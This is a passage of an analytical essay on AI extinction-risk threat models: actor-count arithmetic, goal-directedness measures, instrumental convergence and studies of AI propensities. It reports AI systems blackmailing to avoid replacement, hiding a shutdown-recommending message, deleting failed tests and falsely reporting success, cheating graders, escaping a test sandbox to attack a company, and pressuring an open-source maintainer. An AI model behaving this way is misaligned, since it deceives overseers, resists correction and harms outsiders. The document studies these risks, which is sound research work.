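| 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 20 million | 5% |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | practically 100% |

The risk from ten thousand actors would fall back to 5 percent only if each were 2,000 times less likely to use the weapon than each of the five governments was.

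When capability spreads to many people, it can also change faster than intent. A single government's intentions can change in a week, while its weapons take years to build. In a population of thousands or millions, the share of people with murderous wishes probably changes slowly, because individual changes of heart largely average out, but the number with the means can multiply within a few years if somebody finds an easier method.

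The physician John Sotos built a model of this kind to estimate how long technical civilisations last, on Earth or elsewhere. In Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, *E* is the number of entities that control a means of ending civilisation and *P* is the chance per year that each one triggers it. The chance that civilisation survives for *y* years is

(1 − *P*)ᴱʸ

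and when *P* is small, the median survival time is about 0.7/*EP* years. (For Sotos a civilisation ends when it can no longer communicate across interstellar distances, which could happen with many people still alive.) *P* covers every reason for triggering the means, including folly and faulty design, so it is broader than intent.

Sotos puts *E*, the number of people able to end civilisation, at about two today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. For civilisation to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, *P*, the yearly chance that each of them ends it, must then be no more than 0.00035, or about 1 in 2,900. If *E* rose to 10,000 and *P* fell to one in ten million, the chance of losing civilisation within ten years would be 1 percent. If *E* rose to a million, keeping the risk that low would require *P* below one in a billion, which Sotos thinks may be impossible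 given human nature.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the first use ends civilisation. Sotos describes a 2013 model by Cooper in which each of ten billion people has a one in ten million chance per year of launching an attack. An attack in Cooper's model kills about half the population on average, including about half the potential attackers, and the population takes an average of 8,000 years to fall below 4,000. With the same starting population and rate of attack, Sotos's formula gives civilisation a median lifespan of about six hours.

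### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) and some are grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is roughly that the urn contains a black ball. Under this hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. This threshold is far lower than the one a doomsday weapon has to meet.

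Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history in which Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not keep the discovery secret or confiscate all the glass. Even if no single person could destroy civilisation, the apocalyptic residual would probably include hundreds of people who would each destroy a city. In reality, bombs need materials that are very hard to produce, and he considers this lucky for humanity.

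A world with few capable actors can be vulnerable too. Bostrom imagines a past in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, so that whichever superpower struck first would have survived almost unharmed. Ordinary fear might then have led sensible leaders to attack. In this case the technology changes what capable actors want to do. Bostrom thinks it would help a great deal if even a few powerful states became more peaceable, and that the situation would be less alarming still if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

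He is much less hopeful about changing minds when the means of mass destruction are widespread. Halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows in advance how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation. It might be one or thousands. Halving their number reduces it by only about 0.3 of a power of ten. If every power of ten is equally likely, this prevents disaster in about 10 percent of the dangerous possibilities when they span three powers of ten, and in about 5 percent when they span six.

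The threat depends on how many people have both the wish and the means, so halving the number with the means reduces it as much as halving the number with the wish. The reason to put capability first is that it can be limited far more than intent can. The difficulty of making nuclear material has helped to keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine in a world of eight billion people. No known policy reduces murderous wishes on a similar scale.

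Screening is a partial exception. Bostrom thinks that checking the people who apply to work with a dangerous technology could noticeably reduce the risk for a few years, while the technology still requires special equipment and training. After that, he sees no general solution except much stronger policing and global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a device that sends continuous video to computers and, when something looks suspicious, to human monitors. At about $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1 percent of world output. He says almost nothing in the paper about the dangers of such a system because he thinks people already know them. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns against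 relying too heavily on governance. A surveillance system covering everyone would also give its operators an enormous capability, and the case for building one would depend on trusting their intentions.

### Objections to the arithmetic

The calculation with ten thousand actors leaves out defences. If defences stopped nine attempts in ten, the chance of at least one success in a century would fall from 63 percent to just under 10 percent. Sotos expects critics to say that someone would invent a defence before any such technology could threaten civilisation for long. He replies that new methods of attack may keep appearing, each needing its own defence, and that a defence works only if somebody has deployed it in time and decides to use it. Those are good reasons to doubt that defences would ever be complete, but not to leave partial defences out of an estimate. Sotos's formula can include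 them by counting only the actors who could get past them.

Intent may also be rarer among people with the means. To estimate how large *E* might become, Sotos counts about 180,000 scientists who had published at least five papers in a relevant field. Destructive wishes are probably rarer among them than in the general population because most have careers to lose, and many projects would still need a team. But Sotos also considers someone who acquires the skills specifically to end civilisation. For that person *P* is 1, however unlikely the other scientists are to do harm.

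The assumption that actors decide independently is harder to fix. Suppose an actor's average yearly chance of use is one in a million, but the analyst thinks it equally likely that the chance is zero for all ten thousand actors or two in a million for all of them. The chance of at least one use in a century is then about 43 percent instead of 63 percent. Sotos says that allowing *P* to vary around its average would make survival less likely than his model predicts. That is true if some actors are known to be more dangerous than others, but false if the uncertainty is about a rate they all share.

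Sotos notes that machine intelligences could count towards *E* if they had the means. A thousand copies of one AI system might share nearly all their dispositions, so treating them as a thousand independent actors could be badly wrong. More copies would add almost no risk if the system would never use such a weapon, but if it would use one in certain situations, every copy that encountered one of those situations might try.

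## What intent means for an AI system

If a thousand copies of one AI system share nearly all their dispositions, a threat modeller needs to know what those dispositions are. It is natural to ask what the members of a government or a cult intend, but less clear what intent means for software. Researchers therefore usually ask about goal-directedness, which is how well the pursuit of some outcome explains a system's behaviour.

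### Goals, ability and consciousness

Goal-directedness is different from capability. A strong chess program set to play random legal moves still has everything it needs to win, but its moves aren't aimed at winning. Goal-directedness is also different from autonomy, which is how much a system does without a person approving each step. A program that copies a computer's files every night is very autonomous but has hardly any goal in this sense, because it runs the same steps regardless of the results.

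Consciousness is also separate from having a goal. A chess program works toward checkmate, though almost nobody thinks it feels anything, and a passenger daydreaming on a train is conscious without pursuing anything. An AI system could therefore have a dangerous goal without being conscious, and proof that it was conscious would not show that it had such a goal.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to talk about goals without first settling what goes on inside a mind. He said one can predict what something will do from its physics, from what it was designed to do, or from the assumption that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. He called the last approach the intentional stance. Nobody could predict a chess program's next move by following the electrons, and reading the code would take far too long, but anyone who knows the rules and assumes the program is trying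 to win can rule out most of the bad moves. One can also describe a thermostat as wanting the room at 20 degrees, but one can predict its behavior just as well from how its switch works. For Dennett, describing something as having beliefs and desires is justified when it helps predict what that thing will do.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They begin with a suspected goal and construct a model of how something pursuing it would act. The model can have any level of competence, but is otherwise as random as possible, so that it assumes nothing beyond the goal. They then choose the level of competence that best predicts the real behaviour and compare its predictions with blind guessing. For a single decision, the score is the average of

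log *q* − log (1/*n*)

where *q* is the probability that the model gave to the action actually taken and *n* is the number of actions available. With several decisions, the scores add up.

Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best model also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing gives log 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that wandered at random would score zero. (A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.)

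In a small simulated world, the score fell as MacDermott and colleagues made the behaviour more random. It also fell when they made the goal easier to reach, because reaching an easy goal is weak evidence that anything was aiming for it.

Under this measure, a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. The Palm Springs bomber would therefore score zero for human extinction, because nothing he could do made it more or less likely. That is a reasonable forecast of his effect, but it poorly describes what he wanted. An analyst using the measure on an AI system would detect such a goal only once the system had some power to achieve it, which is late for a threat model.

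Suppose a man can keep his neighbour from getting to work only by slashing the neighbour's tyres. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that someone in this position must appear at least as goal-directed towards the flat tyres as towards the missed day of work. Behaviour alone may therefore fail to distinguish a final goal from a necessary step towards one.

The measure also depends on what the analyst chooses to look at. Any system that always responds the same way to the same situation looks perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues think we would learn little from scoring a language model on the text it produces. The score can also be misleadingly low if the analyst never thinks of the real goal.

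### Measuring effort

A low score might mean that a system has no interest in a goal or that it is bad at reaching it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by asking how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal that someone gives it. Their formula is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

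A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if it did the task badly, and a score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one of their tasks, a model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are 5 to 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure each as often as it likes, but every measurement contains some error. The researchers first ask the model only to estimate a block's height, which shows how well it can measure. They then simulate the towers it would build if it measured that carefully during the larger task. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If a model could reach 17 centimetres but builds towers of 16.2 (both figures are invented), it gains 1.2 of a possible 2 centimetres over random choice, so its score is 0.6.

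Everitt and colleagues tested models available in early 2025, all far behind today's. Most scored below the maximum on some tasks, usually because they took too few measurements. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the test measures a fairly stable property of each model.

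The test's main limitation for judging intent is that it covers only the goal in the instructions, so it cannot show what else a model might be pursuing. A low score could mean that a model is not trying hard, or that its training also rewarded short answers and quick completion, which compete with careful measuring. Judging intent from behaviour is also difficult because, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out, a system with bad objectives may be helpful in order to serve them. The paper therefore examines a model's internal states as well as its behaviour.

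Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask whether a mouse wants a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. These different goals usually predict the same behaviour. They also imagine two mice watching each other. If one turns away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing, and such calculations soon become impossible in practice. In their view, a goal-directedness score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

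No single number measures how goal-directed a system is, but a threat modeller rarely needs one. If a system disables its off switch, the modeller could describe it as wanting to survive or as wanting to finish its task. The choice matters little as long as the description predicts when the system will do it again.

### RAND's missing motive

Whether an AI system would need a goal of killing everyone became a point of dispute in 2025, when Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* at RAND, Herman Kahn's old employer. They set out to test the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer summarised the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

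The team looked at how an AI system might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change. It thought that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but could not rule out extinction by the other two routes. None of the scenarios could happen by accident, Vermeer wrote, and each would be immensely hard to carry out. An AI system would need four things:

- an objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
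- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without people to support it, because someone or something would have to finish off the survivors.

Without all four, the team concluded, the attempt would fail.

The objective differs from the other three items on this list, which are capabilities. Vermeer says the team did not examine whether AI would try to kill everyone, "only whether it could succeed". The study therefore assumes intent, so it cannot show that intent is necessary. It also sets a higher bar than a doomsday weapon has to meet. Vermeer notes that killing 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, which RAND does not count as extinction.

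The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the RAND team had started with the wrong question. People who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in every 8,000 people in the Netherlands, and the country surrendered. An AI system that had gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed. A commenter objected that this changed the question, because RAND had asked about extinction, not conquest.

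The reply handles the order of events well, but it keeps motive on RAND's list. It says that extinction could follow a loss of control "if desired", and it praises RAND for focusing on capabilities. The argument that a system might kill everyone while pursuing something else comes from older work.

### From any goal to the same means

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined a machine given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers. The machine might turn the whole planet, including everyone on it, into computing equipment to help with the proof. Its goal would be harmless and it would have no hostility toward people, but it would kill them because their bodies contain matter it could use.

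The general version of this thought is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to want the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early account of it in 2008, and Nick Bostrom stated it more precisely in 2012. As an argument for catastrophe, it needs several premises:

1. Some future AI systems will choose whatever actions they expect to achieve their final goals.
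2. Survival, resources and other kinds of power help to achieve almost any final goal.
3. Such systems will therefore tend to seek power.
4. Some will seek enough of it to kill or permanently disempower humanity.
5. Developers will not reliably remove this tendency before they release a system.
6. At least one of these systems will succeed.

People usually treat an agent with final goals as one that maximises expected utility, meaning that it gives every outcome a value and picks the action with the highest average value. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes this assumption but admits that it is substantial. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that biological intelligence does not work this way, since humans have no single goal that determines all the others. Language models did not evolve, but they learned from what humans wrote, so they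 may be no closer to maximising expected utility than humans are. But companies have a strong commercial reason to build systems that pursue objectives persistently.

The best-supported premise is that power is useful. A robot that has to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists self-improvement, self-preservation and goal preservation among the common means, and resources are another standard example. Tarsney gives a simple argument that survival is useful. If an agent could bring about the same outcome as its death by staying alive and doing nothing, then staying alive removes none of its options and usually adds some.

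Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a mathematical version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In a simple example, an agent can either shut down for good or walk into a corridor with three rooms and stay in one of them. The designer attaches a different reward to each of the four endings, and we do not know which reward goes where. The rewards can be arranged in 24 ways. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of them, and one of the rooms does in the other 18. Avoiding shutdown is therefore the best plan in three-quarters of the arrangements, because staying active leads to more endings. The theorems cover far more complicated environments, but they rest on the same kind of counting.

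Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows how easily the count can change. In his example, the designer replaces the off state with Dreamland, a closed world where the agent can move between many harmless states, such as counting sheep, but can never leave. With a hundred such states and three rooms, the highest reward falls in Dreamland about 97 percent of the time, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose Dreamland. Thorstad agrees that a sensible agent would see that the hundred states are much alike, but points out that anyone who raises this objection has stopped trusting the count, which was also the reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown. He adds that an agent acts on the values it has, and the ways someone could have rearranged them don't tell us what it will do.

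Turner and colleagues wrote that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. They noted that real systems rarely follow the best possible plan and that designers try to choose good rewards instead of random ones. They only conjectured that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

### Incentives, predictions and degrees

An agent might not seek power even if power is useful for nearly every goal. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow reaches a related conclusion from decision theory. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he finds that desires picked at random make certain choices more likely, such as keeping one's desires and keeping options open, but do not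 guarantee them. Gallow also argues that disempowering humanity may close off options, since it leaves fewer agents to deal with. *The Veto Variable* defends a version of the convergence argument, but concedes that showing which way an agent is pushed, without showing how strongly, "yields an incentive, not a prediction".

Tarsney found that convergence is also limited because it is often impossible to say which of two options gives an agent more power. In a lottery with four possible outcomes, for example, one option might let the agent remove any outcome, leaving the other three equally likely, while another lets it raise one outcome's chance to a half, leaving one-sixth for each of the rest. An agent that would be happy with any of three outcomes but dreads the fourth should remove the fourth, because that makes a good result certain instead of giving it five chances in six. An agent that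 cares about only one outcome should raise that outcome's chance, because a half is better than a third. Convergence therefore cannot help someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals predict which option it will take.

The argument for catastrophe also depends on how much power an AI system would seek. Most people want some money, but very few want to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with states, which seek power without destroying all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere. An AI system with a similarly modest concern for humans might take a lot of power and still leave them alive.

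Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Any agent that maximises expected utility would find such power at least as good as every alternative, whatever its goals, and many would accept large sacrifices or risks to get it. In a world of many strong competitors, where no agent has a good chance of such power, convergence predicts much less.

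If Tarsney is right, intent in these agents would depend on capability and rise with it, whereas the two have been negatively correlated among human actors. Multiplying average intent by average capability would therefore underestimate the threat, as it did for the warehouse with the part-time guard. An agent's good behaviour while it was weak would also be poor evidence of how it would behave once it was strong.

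The remaining dispute is about training. Developers often reward a stand-in for what they want, and the two can differ. Thorstad describes an agent that was trained to open chests with keys but, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. He thinks such failures tell us little about advanced models, which have learned a lot about human morality. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and it refused and gave sound moral reasons. This shows that the model could tell what was wrong with the plan, but it is weak evidence about conduct, since a model may act differently during a task from how it answers a question. Experiments on AI propensities test conduct more directly.

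Tarsney does not know whether training will be a hard problem, but notes that even a 50 percent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough reason to worry. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of how such tendencies change as a language model trains, treats convergence as a claim that holds under some conditions and that researchers have to test. That seems right, because the mathematics supports the existence of an incentive, but for most systems nobody can derive from it how strong the incentive is or whether the system will act on it.

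### The human cases

Omnicidal groups, Perimeter and the nuclear arsenals are each a loose analogy for a way an AI system might kill everyone.

A system whose final goal was the end of all life, like the Palm Springs bomber's, would clearly meet RAND's requirement, but the convergence argument does not need such a goal. The comparison with people also fails because an AI system may be able to run copies of itself that already share its goals. People had difficulty finding colleagues who shared their aim, and that difficulty protected everyone else. An AI system might still need human helpers, as RAND says, but they would not have to know what they were helping with. In other respects an AI system is easier to deal with than a cult leader, because its developers can test it thousands of times before release and retrain it if they dislike what they find.

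Perimeter's purpose came from a leader who might be dead by the time of the launch. An AI system's purpose can similarly come from a user. In April 2023 an anonymous user set up ChaosGPT, using an open-source program that let OpenAI's GPT-4 break a goal into tasks and work through them. The user's instructions included destroying humanity. ChaosGPT searched the web for powerful weapons, found the fifty-megaton bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1961, and posted about it on Twitter. It also tried to enlist another AI agent, which declined.

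Nobody knows whether the user was serious, and the attempt was harmless because the system could do so little. But it makes the first item on RAND's list less reassuring. A system that follows instructions doesn't need a murderous goal of its own if one of its many users will give it one, which takes a single sentence. The intent to use what the developer built would then come from Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, the fraction of people who would choose mass destruction.

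The comparison with Perimeter fails because the Soviet officers had a checklist of three conditions and one action to take, whereas ChaosGPT had an open-ended aim and had to generate the steps itself. Its user therefore could not have foreseen them. An officer might also have refused out of horror or doubt, whereas a model will refuse only if its training has made refusal likely, and a user may be able to get around that training or choose a different model.

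The nuclear arsenals, with worldwide famine as a possible by-product, are the closest parallel to Minsky's machine. Whether deaths caused by an AI system would also be a by-product depends on why it caused them. If it covered farmland with solar panels and people starved, their deaths would be a by-product, because its plan would have worked just as well if they had found food elsewhere. If it killed people because they might switch it off, their deaths would be a means to its goal, and it would have adopted RAND's objective, though not as a final goal.

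This distinction affects how complete the killing would be. RAND's strongest point is that scattered survivors are hard to kill and a process not aimed at them would probably miss some. This is persuasive for a single disaster such as a war, but much less so for a system that keeps changing the planet for its own purposes, because a species can die out from habitat loss without anyone hunting down its last members.

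Warheads also make no plans and do nothing to stop their owners from dismantling them, though officials and contractors may defend an arsenal. By contrast, Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes power-seeking systems as in an "adversarial" relationship with the people who try to stop them.

All three comparisons are least reliable where people held back because they wanted to survive. Governments hoped to outlive any war, and even R.I.S.E. needed a habitable planet. An AI system does not eat or breathe, so fallout or a failed harvest would harm it only by harming the people and machines it relied on. A weapon that killed every human might leave such a system intact and remove the only beings able to switch it off, so self-preservation could be a reason to use the weapon rather than reject it.

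For now, though, any AI system depends on people to run power stations, make chips and repair equipment. A system that aimed to keep operating would have a strong reason to keep those people alive. RAND's requirement that the system be able to carry on alone reflects this dependence. The restraint weakens as robots take over more of the work, and it could end as soon as the dependence did, because it does not require the system to care about anyone.

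People were restrained by moral revulsion as well as by the wish to survive. Fomin, for example, was repelled by the idea of mass murder. Training might give an AI system something that works like this revulsion, and Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o is a small reason for hope. But governments had both kinds of restraint, so when one was weak, the other could still hold them back. An AI system that could survive without people would have only the restraint its developers had managed to train into it.

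### Catastrophe without an aim

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seeking power. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need humans. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people some influence even where they have few formal rights. If AI systems do more of this work at lower cost, institutions will have less reason to look after people who contribute little to them.

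Each step could make sense for whoever takes it. A firm that refuses to automate loses business to one that does, and a government that insists on slower human officials may fall behind its rivals. The changes also reinforce one another, since people with less economic power find it harder to get protective laws passed. Humans might eventually be unable to secure the resources they need to live, even though each AI system had done what its owner asked.

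Testing any of these systems for goal-directedness would reveal nothing alarming. The goals belong to firms, voters and ministries, and none of those goals is to disempower humanity. The process resembles the growth of the nuclear arsenals in this respect.

Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that human influence could shrink without anyone intending it, but the step from there to everyone's death is much more speculative. People who are losing influence can notice it and vote, strike or legislate while they still have some, so the change would have to happen too fast for them to stop it in many countries at once. Even a population with no power may live comfortably if those who control the machines choose to support it. Extinction would need a further step, such as competition so severe that nobody could set aside land and energy for people without falling behind.

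## What tests show about AI propensities

Researchers can observe what a model does as well as ask it what it would do. They put the model in a situation where it could misbehave, run the situation many times and estimate its propensity from how often it misbehaves. A threat modeller can rely on the estimate only if it would hold outside the test, and researchers disagree about how often such estimates do.

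### Blackmail at an invented company

In June 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments in which language models worked as assistants at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model has a goal and reads company email showing that it may be replaced and that an employee who stands in its way is having an affair. Some models blackmailed the employee without being told to. Anthropic also ran versions without the threat of replacement or without a conflict between the model's goal and the company's. The threat and the conflict each made harmful behaviour more common.

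Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, soon criticised this kind of study. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe thrilled researchers by signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted his signs.

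A scenario built to produce blackmail may also prompt the model to commit it. Summerfield and colleagues point out that Anthropic acknowledges, in its supplementary material, that the scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They compare a model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly but isn't violent offstage. They also suspect that the cover story is often what makes the results seem alarming. For example, nobody would see a threat to humanity if a model wavered between two desserts after researchers told it to recommend one and also told it that the other was better.

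The criticism is persuasive about frequency. Suppose that a model would blackmail someone in half of all situations like Anthropic's, but that only one working session in ten million contains such a situation (both figures are invented). A billion sessions would then include 100 such situations and about 50 cases of blackmail. The experiment estimates only the first figure, using a scenario that its designers had adjusted until blackmail occurred, and nobody has measured the second.

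The comparison with an actor is less convincing, because a model that plays a blackmailer with a real email account sends a real threat. Summerfield and colleagues also argue that a capable model without harmful propensities poses a different order of risk, because people can tell it what to do. That is reassuring only if those people are harmless. One user told ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, and that user may not have been harmless.

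### Changing one detail at a time

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same institute, tried to meet these objections. It used 11 office scenarios, several of them variations on one another. In one, an assistant that picks out important messages for a chief executive can hide one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. The researchers varied 12 details independently. Six were strategic, meaning they should matter to a system pursuing a goal, such as whether its goal conflicts with the company's and whether a person will review its actions. The other six ranged from instructions about acting independently to the scenario's date.

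In the first versions, the models typically never misbehaved, so the researchers had to change the scenarios until some did. This creates a risk of circular analysis. Suppose a researcher tries twenty versions of a scenario that threatens the model, keeps the one with the most misbehaviour, and then removes the threat. Misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because the chosen version had scored high partly by luck. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by testing each change on randomly chosen models and random combinations of the 12 details.

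Järviniemi and colleagues collected 628,653 runs from 23 models. Strategic and non-strategic details explained the misbehaviour about equally well. Giving a model a goal, or putting that goal in conflict with people's, increased misbehaviour in 92 percent of the cases where it had a clear effect. But whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything made little difference. This is some evidence against the assumption behind instrumental convergence that a system chooses actions for their results. The researchers suggest that the models may have responded more to whatever was prominent in the story. They also warn that they had often made what misbehaviour would achieve less conspicuous than the threats and conflicts.

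Most of the misbehaviour was mild, and some of it may have been innocent. In one scenario, recent Claude models failed to send an urgent email when their goal conflicted with the user's, often because they stopped to ask for clarification. The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are well behind today's models.

Some models also remarked, unprompted, that they were being tested, and the recent Claude models did so most often. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it seems.

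Studying ordinary use is another way to avoid contrived scenarios. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, which are AI systems that write and edit software. Severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success each appeared in about 2 percent of sessions. One agent deleted a software test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the set. These rates are shares of all sessions, including any in which the agent had no reason or opportunity to misbehave, so the propensity itself may be higher. The study also had no comparison condition, so it cannot show what caused the behaviour.

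### Cheating rates from 0.8 to 62.8 percent

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan began publishing its own comparison of models, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of every variant. An agent cheats if, for example, it tampers with the scorer or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

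| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its rank among models with similar scores is uncertain, but the difference between 4.1 and 50.9 percent is too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

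Capability might explain some of the spread, since it could either raise or lower cheating rates. NIST, the American standards agency, has warned that more capable models may become better at finding new ways to cheat. But the strongest models are among those that cheat least, which suggests that this is not the main influence. A stronger model also has less need to cheat. Suppose two models take a shortcut in half of the cases where they get stuck. If the weaker one gets stuck on 80 percent of tasks and the stronger one on 10 percent, they will cheat in 40 and 5 percent of runs, an eightfold difference, even though both respond to being stuck in the same way.

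The seven lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's test all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which may reflect how those developers train their models as well as how capable the models are. Gray Swan could separate the two influences by comparing only the runs in which each model had failed to find an honest solution. The overall rate is still useful to someone choosing an agent, who cares how often it will cheat rather than why.

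Instructions also affect how often models cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. The models cheated in 33.0 percent of runs without any warning, and in 8.5 percent when the instructions listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure. Four models cheated more when warned, but each model attempted each task only once under each set of instructions, so some of these increases may be due to chance. A threat modeller who used only one of the two averages could misjudge how often the same models cheat under the other instructions by a factor of about four.

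Even an accurate cheating rate concerns shared storage and test scores, while a threat model concerns mass death. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays the view that such cheating is a warning about the greater danger. Among people the link is weak, since most of those who falsify their expenses never hurt anyone. AI systems provide some direct evidence of a link between minor and serious misconduct. Faisal reports that, according to Anthropic's research, models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 of them had exchanged messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Their cheating had extended to an attack on a real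 company, though that is still very far from an attempt to kill people.

### An attack on a real software project

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge in which agents attacked outsiders. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project (software that anyone can inspect and help write) and created fake identities to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute said no harm resulted.

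*UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the UK's AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, according to an AISI statement quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. The overall rate, about 8 percent of runs, is not the propensity of any one model, because it averages Mythos 5 with models that took no unauthorised actions.

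The complaint that scenarios are contrived is weaker here, because nobody had designed the challenge to tempt a model into attacking strangers. But the institute had left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block misuse, and neither Mythos 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol was sold in that form. The incident is therefore good evidence of what Mythos 5 would do without those safeguards, but weaker evidence of what the version on sale would do.

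### How training changes a propensity

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what the developers wanted, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers wanted, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned.

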